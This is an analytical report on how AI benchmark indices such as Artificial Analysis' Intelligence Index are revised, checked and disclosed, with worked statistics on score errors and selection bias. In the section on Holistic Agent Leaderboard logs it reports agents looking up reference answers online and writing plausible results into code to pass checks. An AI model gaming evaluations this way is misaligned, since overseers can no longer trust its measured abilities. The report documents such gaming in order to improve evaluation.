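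| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −1.00 |

None of the differences was significant. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Llama 4 Maverick passed this test even though Meta had advertised the Arena rating of a different version, so an accurate score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a company's other claims are accurate.

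The test would miss moderate errors, because with a standard error of 2.8 points, a developer's score would have to differ from Epoch's by about 5.5 points to count as significant. The standard errors are about as large as the uncertainty from having only 198 questions. Since both sides used the same questions, much of that uncertainty should cancel out when their scores are compared, so the real margin of error is probably narrower than the test assumes.

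The average over all eight models gives a more precise answer. The developers' scores were 0.7 points higher than Epoch's on average, with a 95% interval of roughly ±1.9, and were higher for six of the eight models. Developers may therefore exaggerate their scores slightly in general, but not by much. Epoch compared scores for only one model per developer, released between 2023 and 2025, and only on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice. Developers have more ways to get a higher score on a test that requires a harness.

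The same calculation can be done for Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Artificial Analysis scored Astra 1.2 points and Sol 2.6 points higher than OpenAI did. Artificial Analysis' standard error with 198 attempts is at most 3.6 points, so z is about 0.3 in size for Astra and 0.7 for Sol, and the two organisations' scores agree. On AutomationBench, OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra, and Artificial Analysis found that Astra completed every objective without breaking a guardrail on 41.6% of the private tasks.

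These matches are good evidence that Artificial Analysis was running Astra properly on the new tests by the time it published version 4.3. They don't show that the launch run was correct, because neither test was in the index at launch.

### A checking procedure

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. An evaluator can stop once one of them explains the missing points. They should also run each check on the old model, because an inflated old score produces the same tie.

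1. **Compare the unrounded scores with the expected gap.** If the new model should have led by less than about 1.4 points, chance is a sufficient explanation.

2. **Recalculate the total from its parts.** This catches a wrong weight or a copying mistake. Small differences are normal. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of models with their index scores, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories. These average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. He warns that the frozen AA-Briefcase rating can also cause a difference, because the rating shown on the website may change later.

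3. **Compare the two models test by test.** A match on every test suggests that the old model answered. One large drop shows where to look next.

4. **Look for outside results on the same tests.** A developer's score may use a different harness or effort level, so the evaluator should check those before treating a difference as an error. A different index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Lee reports a four-point lead for Astra, can justify a closer look but can't locate a fault.

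5. **Read the records of the run.** The evaluator should check the returned model name, the effort setting, the token counts and the stop reasons, then count blank and cut-off replies separately for each test and each hour. An overall failure rate of 1% could be harmless, or it could mean that a fifth of one small test is missing.

6. **Compare the saved answers.** The largest question sets come first, with attention to identical wrong answers. A second run of the old model provides the baseline.

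7. **Have people regrade a sample of the answers marked wrong.** Suppose a model scored 60% but deserved 65%. One in eight of the answers marked wrong is then actually correct, so a sample of 100 should contain about 12 of them. The sample needs to include both models, and the people grading it shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. Kim and colleagues recommend checking a model grader against known answers separately for each model it grades, because its errors can favour some models over others.

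8. **Rerun the suspicious test.** The evaluator should run both models at the same time, through a second endpoint or harness if one is available. A single rerun of a small test may settle nothing. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, with three attempts per task, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of up to 5 points. To detect a 5-point fault reliably, the evaluator may need about twelve attempts per task for each model, or 792 in total for each.

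## How should an index be revised after a disputed result?

An index provider can respond to a disputed score in three ways. It can correct an error, such as a wrong answer key, and regrade the saved answers. It can rerun a test on the model with the same questions. Or it can change what the index measures by adding, removing or reweighting tests.

These responses have different consequences for the old score. If the provider corrects an error, the old score was wrong, and the provider should say so. If it reruns a test, it has two measurements of the same thing and should normally average them, unless it knows that the first run was faulty. If it changes what the index measures, the old score is as accurate as it was, so the provider has no reason to alter it.

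After GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 61, Artificial Analysis made all three kinds of changes, often in the same release. Within a week, Astra's score fell to 53 and Sol's to 47, although neither model had changed.

### From version 4.2 to version 5.0.1

| Version | Date (2026) | Corrections and reruns | Changes in what the index measures | Private share | Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
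| 4.1.1 | 6 August | | | about 20% | 0.3 points |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Grading of SciCode and AA-LCR; ratings on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, removed GPQA Diamond, changed most weights | 40% | 4 points |
| 4.3 | By 9 September | Image handling on GDP.pdf | Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced 2.1; AutomationBench-AA replaced τ³-Banking | 45% | 6 points |
| 5 | 27 October | Faulty questions in AA-Omniscience | Added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR; replaced Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt with newer versions | 60% | |
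| 5.0.1 | November | Regraded CritPt | None | 60% | |

The private share is the total weight of benchmarks with unpublished questions or answers. The announcement of version 5 puts Astra at 57, one point behind Claude Opus 5.5. It compares Astra with OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol instead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Version 5.0.1 was only a correction, in which Artificial Analysis regraded CritPt. Two small releases in September also did not change the tests or weights. Version 4.3.1 introduced newer judge models for the office-work tests, and version 4.3.2 changed the formula that turns the judges' verdicts into ratings.

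The image fix in version 4.3 gave models different input, so they presumably had to answer the GDP.pdf questions again. Astra's score fell from 33.2% to 31% and Sol's from 28.2% to 27%. Astra's lead on that test shrank slightly, so not all of the September changes helped Astra.

Some updates mixed corrections with other changes to the test. For the new version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis corrected ambiguous or wrong questions by rewriting them, but it also removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones. On the benchmark's own scale, models scored an average of 2 points lower. The company didn't report how much of that drop came from the corrections.

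The new CritPt test could create a tie. The revised benchmark has 70 questions, but Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had all solved in every attempt. Suppose one of those seven solves 20 of the remaining 40 questions, and so does another model that had solved only 27 of the 30 easier ones. They score 71% and 67% on the full test, but both score 50% on the hard subset. Dropping the easier questions leaves more room for future models to improve, but it also hides the second model's three mistakes on those questions.

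### How much of the four-point lead came from the revision?

The published weights allow a rough estimate using the same arithmetic as for the launch scores. Astra's lead over Sol grew by about 3.7 points, from 0.3 on version 4.1.1 to 4 on version 4.2.

The revision added only 0.41 index points to the effect of Astra's fall in hallucinations. The 41-point improvement was worth 1.64 index points at the old weight of 4% and 2.05, half of the published lead, at the new weight of 5%.

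| Change in version 4.2 | Approximate effect on Astra's lead |
|---|---|
| **New tests** | |
| AA-Briefcase at 15% (Astra ahead by about 85 Elo) | +0.64 |
| GDP.pdf at 10% (Astra ahead by 5 points) | +0.50 |
| **New weights for old tests** | |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination: 4% to 5% | +0.41 |
| GDPval-AA: 20% to 10% | +0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: 16% to 10% | +0.30 to +0.42 |
| τ³-Banking: 14% to 5% | +0.18 to +0.27 |
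| All other changes in weight, including the removal of GPQA | −0.15 |
| **Corrections** | |
| Astra's deficit on GDPval-AA revised from 80 Elo to 45 | +0.18 |
| Grading repairs on SciCode and AA-LCR | 0 to +0.45 |
| **Total** | **+2.5 to +3.1** |

Adding the original 0.3 gives a lead of 2.8 to 3.4 points. The published figure of 4 may be the difference between two rounded scores, in which case the real lead could have been anywhere from just over 3 to just under 5. The new tests and the new weights each added a little over a point. The corrections probably added less, even if the grading repairs reversed all of Astra's losses on SciCode and AA-LCR.

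The estimate assumes that the smaller GDPval-AA deficit, which Artificial Analysis reported on 9 September, already applied on 4 September. It also assumes that the unexplained part of Astra's launch-day loss came from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and not from the physics test CritPt.

Version 4.3 supports the second assumption. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra led Sol by 19.2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which added 1.9 points to its index lead. AutomationBench-AA added about 0.4. Adding up the contributions from every part of the index except CritPt gives a lead of about 5.9 points, almost exactly the published 6. If CritPt alone had caused the missing loss at launch, Astra would have trailed Sol there by 13 to 18 points, and its lead on version 4.3 would have been only 4 to 5 points. Astra therefore probably did worse than Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which left the index within a week.

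The choice of weights mattered as much as the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis could have added the same two tests at the same weights and reduced the weights of all the remaining old tests in proportion. Without any corrections, Astra would then have led by about 1.3 points, compared with about 2.7 under the weights the company chose. Both sets of weights are defensible, but readers who saw the smaller lead would probably have kept arguing about the tie.

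### Planned improvement or a fitted result?

Artificial Analysis presented version 4.2 as an early release of changes it had already planned for version 5. It wanted harder, more realistic tests and more private ones. When it released version 4.3, it added that each change "stands on its own merits".

Several facts support this. In August, before Astra's launch, the blogger datamager estimated when the best models would pass 90% on each test in the index. They had already done so on GPQA Diamond, and datamager expected them to do so on Terminal-Bench 2.1 around October. An outsider using public data therefore expected Artificial Analysis to need replacements for both tests soon.

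The changes also didn't put Astra first. Claude Fable 5.1 still led on version 4.2, and Claude Opus 5.5 led on version 5. Other comparisons changed more than Astra's did. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 points on version 5.

If a provider changes an index just after a surprising result, and the result then looks less surprising, readers can't tell whether the index has become more accurate or just closer to what people expected. The choice of tests is also open to objection, because Artificial Analysis already knew how Astra and Sol compared on AA-Briefcase when it added that test. It had published the comparison at Astra's launch.

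The pattern of removals partly supports this objection. At launch, Astra was known to have lost to Sol on four tests: GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking, SciCode and AA-LCR. Together they made up 48% of the index, but their share fell to 30% in version 4.2, 25% in version 4.3 and zero in version 5. The two benchmarks on which Astra had clearly gained, AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, went from 24% to 25% of the index and are still in it in updated form.

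Much of this pattern has an innocent explanation. All four tests were public, and the company wanted more private ones. GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking were in the same category as AA-Briefcase, so they were the obvious tests to cut when that test was added. Hu and colleagues found that SciCode's tests could reject correct solutions. But datamager expected SciCode and τ³-Banking to remain useful beyond 2028, so saturation wasn't the reason for removing them. The version 5 announcement lists SciCode, GDPval-AA and AA-LCR as removed but doesn't give a reason for each.

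Nothing suggests that Artificial Analysis chose the weights to help Astra. But it hadn't published its plans before the launch, so outsiders can't check which changes it had already decided on.

The revisions also don't show that the original tie was a mistake. The company never withdrew the score of 61, and other evaluators got similar results. The French trade site LeMagIT reported on 4 September that Vals AI hadn't found a major advance in its independent tests either. A reader can accept both that Astra was about level with Sol on version 4.1.1 and that version 4.3 is a better test of what people now use models for.

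### Why checking only surprising scores creates a bias

An honest evaluator can still bias an index by checking only disappointing results. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models, and faults make ten of the scores 3 points too low and another ten 3 points too high. These errors cancel out in the average. The evaluator then investigates only the disappointing scores and corrects the ten that are too low. Each correction is right, but the average is now 0.3 points too high because the only errors left are the ten scores that favour the models.

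Reruns can cause the same problem even if there are no faults. Suppose an evaluator reruns a test whenever a model scores below its true level, and publishes the second result. Half the time, the first result is above the true level, by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, and the evaluator keeps it. The other half of the time, the second result replaces it and is correct on average. The published score is therefore too high by

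½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4 standard deviations

That is about 1.4 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where chance can give a score a standard deviation of 3.6 points. It would be only about 0.2 points on the whole index, because the errors on different tests partly cancel out.

The choice of tests is open to the same bias. Suppose a new model beats the old one by 5 points on five of an index's ten equally weighted tests and loses by 5 points on the other five, so the models tie. The provider looks closely at the five tests the new model lost, finds real flaws in two, and removes those two from the index. The new model now leads by 1.25 points. Every benchmark has flaws, so the provider might have found two equally bad tests among the five the new model won if it had examined those as closely.

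Artificial Analysis applies each correction to every model, which helps, but the bias comes from the earlier choice of which tests and scores to examine. A provider can reduce this bias by picking a score at random for each one it investigates because it looks wrong, and examining both equally closely. It should also decide what counts as a fault before it sees how a repair would change the ranking.

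### Changing published figures without a note

Readers also need to see that a score has changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) rewrote the launch article on Astra, which is still at the original address but is now dated 9 September. The article begins with Astra sharing first place with Claude Fable 5.1. It doesn't mention that the index had changed twice since the launch, or that Astra had gained almost nothing on the version in use at the time.

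Astra's lead over Sol on the Coding Agent Index also changed, from 1.9 points at launch to 7 points in the rewritten article. Readers who want the original results have to rely on others who copied them, such as Willison or The Next Web.

OpenAI also changed the figures in its own launch announcement. In a Fortune article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page. OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, took it down and put it back about two hours later. A copy from 5:20 p.m. had different figures for five metrics, and some changed again by the next day.

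| Figure | First copy (2:23 p.m.) | About three hours later | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI's version), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but changes to Fable 5.1's score moved Astra's lead from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15. Other edits didn't help OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each gained 1 to 2 points on a health benchmark, and Sol's higher ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller. OpenAI told Forlini it might restore Sol's old score because the new one came from a reasoning level customers can't use.

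OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and setups, and that it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates. Random variation doesn't explain why OpenAI chose one run over another. In one case the reason is fairly clear. A draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published page gave 99.9%. These match the model's scores in OpenAI's adapter at max and high effort, respectively. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort, so it had probably just switched to the better of two real results.

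Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for its marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, since the model and the test setup are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He suggested that companies report what changed about a test whenever they revise its score. Readers could then have distinguished a corrected error from a rerun done to get a better score.

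### How Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath

Epoch AI handled a much larger correction more openly. FrontierMath is its set of difficult mathematics problems, divided into Tiers 1–3 and the research-level Tier 4. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but promised a full human review before publishing new scores.

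The corrected version came out on 12 June. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the following numbers.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Problems removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 |

The errors affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores rose but the rankings stayed similar, which is what one would expect if many of the old answers were wrong.

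Epoch announced the errors in FrontierMath a month before it had new scores, so readers had no reason to suspect it of waiting to see who would benefit. It reviewed the whole benchmark, not only the problems that one disappointing model had failed, and kept the first version available. The revision did involve conflicts of interest, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but Epoch discloses this on the same page.

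Correcting a benchmark is easier to defend than redesigning an index, because mathematicians can agree that an answer is wrong, but no proof can establish whether office work should count for 15% or 20% of the index. The provider's procedure therefore matters more for decisions about weights.

### Schedules and rules set in advance

One remedy is to change tests and weights only on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter, so that the timing of a change doesn't depend on any model's launch. Corrections should be exempt, because a known error shouldn't stay in place for three months.

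Artificial Analysis has no published schedule for revising its index, and its revisions have often come close together. In 2025 it released version 2.1 on 5 August, version 2.2 the next day and version 3.0 on 2 September. The quick changes of September 2026 were therefore not unusual for the company. A quarterly schedule would have kept GPQA Diamond in the index for a few more weeks, but that would have done little harm because its weight was only 6%.

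The provider needs rules for what to change as well as a schedule. Datamager proposes that an index should have at least three tests that are too hard for the best models, give no test more than 40% of the measurement, and replace any test that is expected to saturate within six months. Under the last rule, GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1 would have been due for replacement regardless of Astra's score. Replacing τ³-Banking and SciCode would have needed another justification, such as faulty grading.

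Such rules determine when a test is removed but not which test replaces it. A provider could publish its candidate tests and their weights before a major model comes out, or give a dated copy to someone outside the company if it wants to keep its plans from competitors. Artificial Analysis took a small step in this direction on 4 September, when it announced that the private share would rise further in version 5. A list of candidate tests and weights dated August would have settled most of the argument about Astra.

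### Old and new scores side by side

Providers can also publish scores on both the old and new versions for a while. For Astra and Sol, this would have required no new tests, because Artificial Analysis had already run both models on version 4.1.1. The company could have printed "61 and 61 on version 4.1.1; 53 and 47 on version 4.3" under the new chart. It could also have published an exact version of the estimate above, since it has the unrounded scores for every test.

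Later models cost more to include because the provider has to run them on tests it no longer uses. A full run of Astra cost about $3,000 at launch. Running only the first few new models on both versions of the index would be enough to show how the revision affects different kinds of model.

Readers lose the historical record when a revised index doesn't overlap with the previous version. The website Globaia used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index to chart AI progress since 2023, but switched to Epoch's index in November because version 5 of the Intelligence Index re-scored only the newest models. Datamager had to recover old leaderboards from the Internet Archive because Artificial Analysis no longer displays them.

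Corrections need a dated note with the reason, the models affected, and their scores before and after. Artificial Analysis came close to this with its August patch. It named the old and new graders, reported that most models had moved by less than a point, and identified the model with the largest change. Its announcement of version 4.2 describes the grading repairs to SciCode and AA-LCR but doesn't report how much they changed any model's score. Those changes would have been the most useful numbers to publish, because Astra's losses on these two tests were in doubt.

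### A scale that links the versions

Harder tests make scores fall even when models improve. When version 4 of the index came out in January 2026, the top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to VentureBeat. Datamager noticed that the top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 a year later, although the models had become much better.

To deal with this, Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, with version 5. It puts models released years apart on one scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* explains that the Progress Index uses item response theory, the method behind Epoch's index.

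Epoch's formula from the first section can link an old test to a new one through a model that took both. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and the model scores 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one. Its ability is then about 14 points above the old test's difficulty and 14 points below the new test's, so the new test is 28 points harder. A later model scores 50% on the new test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. It is therefore 14 points stronger than the first model, and the formula predicts that it would have scored 94% on the old test. Without the link, a reader would see only that the top score had fallen from 80% to 50%.

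Old scores on such a scale can still change, as Epoch AI's do when new results come in. Epoch says it may also revisit the two models that fix the scale. Datamager's alternative freezes the scores of old models and places new ones relative to them. This stops new tests from changing old scores, but it also stops better evidence from correcting them, so a faulty score would remain a reference point for later models.

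The distances between models are also less certain than their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a linked scale to estimate how fast quality-adjusted AI prices were falling. In a preregistered check, Zhu removed the benchmarks that models might have seen in training. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 with the original order. But the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original estimate of 0.73. A linked scale can therefore correctly place Astra ahead of Sol without reliably measuring the gap between them.

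A linked scale would not have prevented the dispute over Astra either. It adjusts for a new test being harder for all models, but not for the test suiting one model better than another. If Astra beats Sol by 19 points on a new terminal test, its estimated ability rises relative to Sol's, just as its score does in a weighted average. The provider still has to choose the tests, and readers need to know when and why it chose them.

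## Who checks the index providers, and what should they publish?

No outside body appears to audit the Intelligence Index regularly, although a government has already used it to help decide which companies to support. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a competition to develop the country's own foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies use to build other products. Four teams remained in August 2026, and the evaluation that eliminated one of them included the index. The ministry raised its support for the other three to 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation*.

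### The index in South Korea's competition

The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to test the teams' models, as 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*. The index counted for 25 of the 100 points, and a state agency's own benchmark counted for another 15. Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 points, and two panels of users awarded up to 25. After the eliminated team, Motif Technologies, objected, the ministry released the detailed scores, which Kim (2026) lists in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

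| Team | Index score | Converted (max. 25) | State benchmark (max. 15) | Experts (max. 35) | Users (max. 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35.0 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37.4 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31.0 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47.4 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ministry divided each index score by four. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, so it would have needed about 13 more index points to catch up. If a testing fault had lowered Motif's index score by four points, roughly the effect some readers suspected in Astra's case, Motif would have lost only one point in the competition.

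The conversion rule mattered much more. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports Motif's complaint that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about 4 points. If the ministry had given the top scorer all 25 points and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished with 78.9 points and LG with 77.6, and LG would have been eliminated instead. The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the teams and announced them publicly.

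Teams were also suspected of having trained their models for the test. AfterQuery, an American data company, had approached them with data and methods that it said could raise particular benchmark scores, according to *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"* (서, 2026). The article doesn't report that any team accepted. Artificial Analysis acknowledged that such training can raise scores without improving a model and said it was strengthening its safeguards, according to *독파모 ‘벤치맥싱’ 논란에 AAII 입장…"평가 방법론 지속 업데이트"* (김, 2026).

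The ministry answered the suspicion by citing Artificial Analysis, which had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. The company was therefore vouching for the results of its own test. An industry source told 서 that Artificial Analysis sees only what a model returns through its API. Those answers can reveal that the model has memorised a test, but not what data its developer used.

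Astra's score added to the doubts in September, when the ministry was already reconsidering its method for the third round. 서 (2026) collected proposals in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggested using foreign indices only as a pass mark or with a weight of 20–30%, which includes the 25% the ministry had used. Park Seung-hee of the company Nara Knowledge Information wanted the ministry to record which model version and system it had tested so others could check the results.

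Such a record should also include the index version, because changing the tests between rounds could lower a model's score even if the model had improved.

### What Artificial Analysis discloses

The Artificial Analysis methodology page gives the weights, the number of attempts, the names of the graders, the retry rule, the limits on turns and running time, and the changes in each version. It also includes many of the prompts word for word. An outsider can use this information to build a similar test, but not to check a particular score.

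Artificial Analysis also sells a data feed with separate scores for each benchmark, which allows a partial check. The feed's documentation includes an example entry for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 at max effort, with an index score of 32. Adding up the benchmark scores, each multiplied by its weight, gives 31.4, which would round to 31. The frozen AA-Briefcase rating could explain the gap if it was about 16 Elo points higher than the one in the feed. An outsider can't confirm this without the frozen rating.

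The feed omits the information needed to investigate further, including results for individual questions, the number of failed requests, and the endpoint, output limit and harness version behind each score. The reasoning effort appears only as part of the model's name. According to the methodology page, someone reviews every question that fails 30 times, but the page doesn't give the number of such questions for each model.

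The feed also gives no margin of error for the index score. Artificial Analysis based its general estimate of less than ±1% on more than ten runs of "certain models". Noise can differ between models, so readers would need to know which models it ran and see the score from each run.

Artificial Analysis already publishes this kind of information for other tests. The same feed gives refusal rates for cybersecurity tests and 95% confidence intervals for scores that describe a model's writing style. The company could add similar fields for the index.

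The version number in the feed is also incomplete. A small update, such as 5.0.1, can change scores, but Artificial Analysis says the feed reports only the first two parts of the number. By 3 December the index had reached version 5.0.2, and the feed's list of benchmarks included Terminal-Bench 4.1 instead of 4.0. A researcher who downloaded scores before and after this change would see the same version number.

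Small updates may already have changed the gap at the top. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 when version 5 came out, but Artificial Analysis' *The model intelligence API* lists it at 59.1 and Astra at 56.9. A score that rounds to 58 is at most 58.5, so Opus has gained at least 0.6 points. The November regrading of CritPt could explain the increase, but the page doesn't give a reason.

### Estimated scores that look measured

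Some index scores are estimates. The website has labelled them "Estimate (independent evaluation forthcoming)", mostly for older models. But users of the data feed found no clear label in it, so they couldn't remove the estimates before studying long-term trends.

The problem remained in early December 2026, because the feed's specification still had no field to distinguish estimates from measured scores. The documentation defines an empty value as "not measured", so a user could reasonably assume that every number came from a test.

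Estimates may be less common on version 5. Raschka, whose online gallery copies index scores, found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of his models at the start of November, but only 15 had a version 5 total. Artificial Analysis had evidently left most of the older models without a score instead of estimating one. Raschka's gallery still copies an estimate when a model's page shows one. A yes-or-no field in the feed could mark which scores are estimates.

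### Checking a test that must stay secret

The private tests that now make up 60% of the index also stop outsiders from repeating the evaluation, so a fault in one could stay hidden longer than a fault in a public test.

The secrecy is also incomplete, because a developer could learn the questions by keeping and studying the requests to its API.

An index provider could give a trusted auditor the questions, answers and logs under a confidentiality agreement. A log is the record of a run, including the model's answers and the commands it gave. The auditor could then publish its findings without revealing the questions. The auditor should choose which scores to examine, because a provider could leave out its weakest results.

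Providers can also release a sample of the questions. Artificial Analysis offers a small public version of AA-Briefcase, which shows others what the tasks are like. A random sample would be better evidence of quality than one the provider chose, because reviewers could generalize from it to all the questions. If careful reviewers found no faults in 100 randomly chosen questions, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the questions were faulty.

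Index providers can publish logs after a delay or in encrypted form. Private tests made up about 20% of the index when Astra launched, so Artificial Analysis could release the logs for the other 80% without revealing any private questions. Several tests in that 80%, including GDPval-AA, SciCode and Terminal-Bench 2.1, have since left the index. Their logs would show whether Astra submitted incomplete files or received blank replies.

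Encryption would help with questions that are still in use. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes its logs in encrypted archives, with a script that anyone can use to decrypt them. This keeps the text out of ordinary web searches, though it wouldn't stop a developer who wanted the questions.

A second evaluator can also run the same test. CritPt publishes its questions but keeps its answers private, and Artificial Analysis runs a free service that grades model solutions submitted by approved laboratories and researchers. Each submission must cover every problem, and users can make only ten requests a day by default. The service returns the average accuracy and the number of timeouts and grading errors, but not the answers.

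Having a second evaluator run the model independently is a good way to check the endpoint, the effort setting and the prompts. It can't reveal a fault in the grader, because both evaluators use the same one. To find such a fault, someone outside the grading team has to see the private answers.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found in its logs

The project behind the leaderboard kept logs of its 21,730 runs, containing about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search 1,634 of the logs, from three benchmarks, for particular kinds of behaviour, then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand.

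They found faults that could raise or lower scores. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure, because agents often recover from such problems. In eight cases, agents on the web-search test AssistantBench found the reference answer online. On two other tests, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the checks.

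The most serious fault was in a harness from the official code of TAU-bench, a customer-service test. The harness's worked examples included tasks from the test itself. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and withdrew the results.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes further errors in the logs that the team hadn't noticed. The outside audit it reports took a few days and required no new model runs.

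The largest error affected TAU-bench Airline, in which a model changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. A general-purpose harness often stopped after its last message without formally ending the conversation, so only 51% of its attempts were graded and the rest counted as failures. A harness made for the test had 98% of its attempts graded.

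On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the general harness had trailed by 13 points across nine models. When Liu graded the missing attempts under the benchmark's own rule, the harness's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. Much of the gain came from tasks that a model passes if it leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require changing the database, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%.

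Kapoor and colleagues concluded that general harnesses sacrifice accuracy. The audit removes one piece of evidence for this, but the task-specific harness also did better in most comparisons on two other benchmarks, whose grading Liu didn't examine.

Liu also found that the leaderboard had counted some model calls twice when calculating costs. One run listed at $149.98 actually cost $74.99. The double counting affected only some runs, so it changed which models looked like good value. Also, 68% of the published airline records attributed the grader's actions to the model.

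The leaderboard's team confirmed all three errors within five weeks and added warnings to the website, but by 3 November it hadn't changed the figures. Liu's first report also mistakenly classified 73 attempts as ungraded when the grader had run, and Liu later published a correction. Outsiders could check both the leaderboard and the audit because the logs and scripts were public.

Liu also examined a grader that the Intelligence Index used. In August, Artificial Analysis adopted version 1.0.1 of the τ²-bench software for τ³-Banking. Liu regraded saved runs and found that this version's corrections moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among the 17 entries on the benchmark's own leaderboard. Liu considers the corrections right, and the developers had announced them, but a reader who compared scores from before and after the update would have mistaken a change in the grader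 for a difference between models.

### Investors, customers and early access

An index provider depends on some of the people who have an interest in its results. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Artificial Analysis as an independent testing authority and discloses that Ng has invested in it. The investment doesn't show that Ng has influenced a score, but readers should know about it when they read the praise.

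Other providers have similar ties. Arena sells evaluations to laboratories whose models it ranks, Google DeepMind funded work behind Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI gave the Holistic Agent Leaderboard free API credits. Free credits make expensive tests possible, but they can also make it cheaper to test one company's models than another's.

Early access may give developers more leverage over index providers than money does. OpenAI's launch page for Astra already included the Intelligence Index score, so Artificial Analysis must have tested the model before the public could use it. A provider that loses such access can't publish on launch day, when interest is greatest. Any pressure on Artificial Analysis evidently didn't prevent an unflattering result in this case.

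Developers who see their scores before publication have much more reason to report errors that lower their scores than errors that raise them. This creates the same upward bias as rechecking only disappointing results. Providers should therefore state who saw a score in advance and whether anyone asked for a rerun.

Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron said the company's September changes weren't a reaction to any particular event, including Motif's elimination, according to 장 (2026), in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*. He said the company was concentrating on the best general way to measure AI. His statement is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without plans published in advance.

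Official guidance on benchmark evaluation is voluntary. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Such guidance can give providers a common standard, but someone still has to check whether they follow it.

### A release checklist

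The following information would let outsiders check most scores without seeing any private questions.

| Publish with each score | What it would reveal | Available from Artificial Analysis in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index version and date of the run | Changes of test or grader | Full version on the website, shortened in the feed |
| Whether the score is measured or estimated | Scores without a test behind them | Not marked in the feed |
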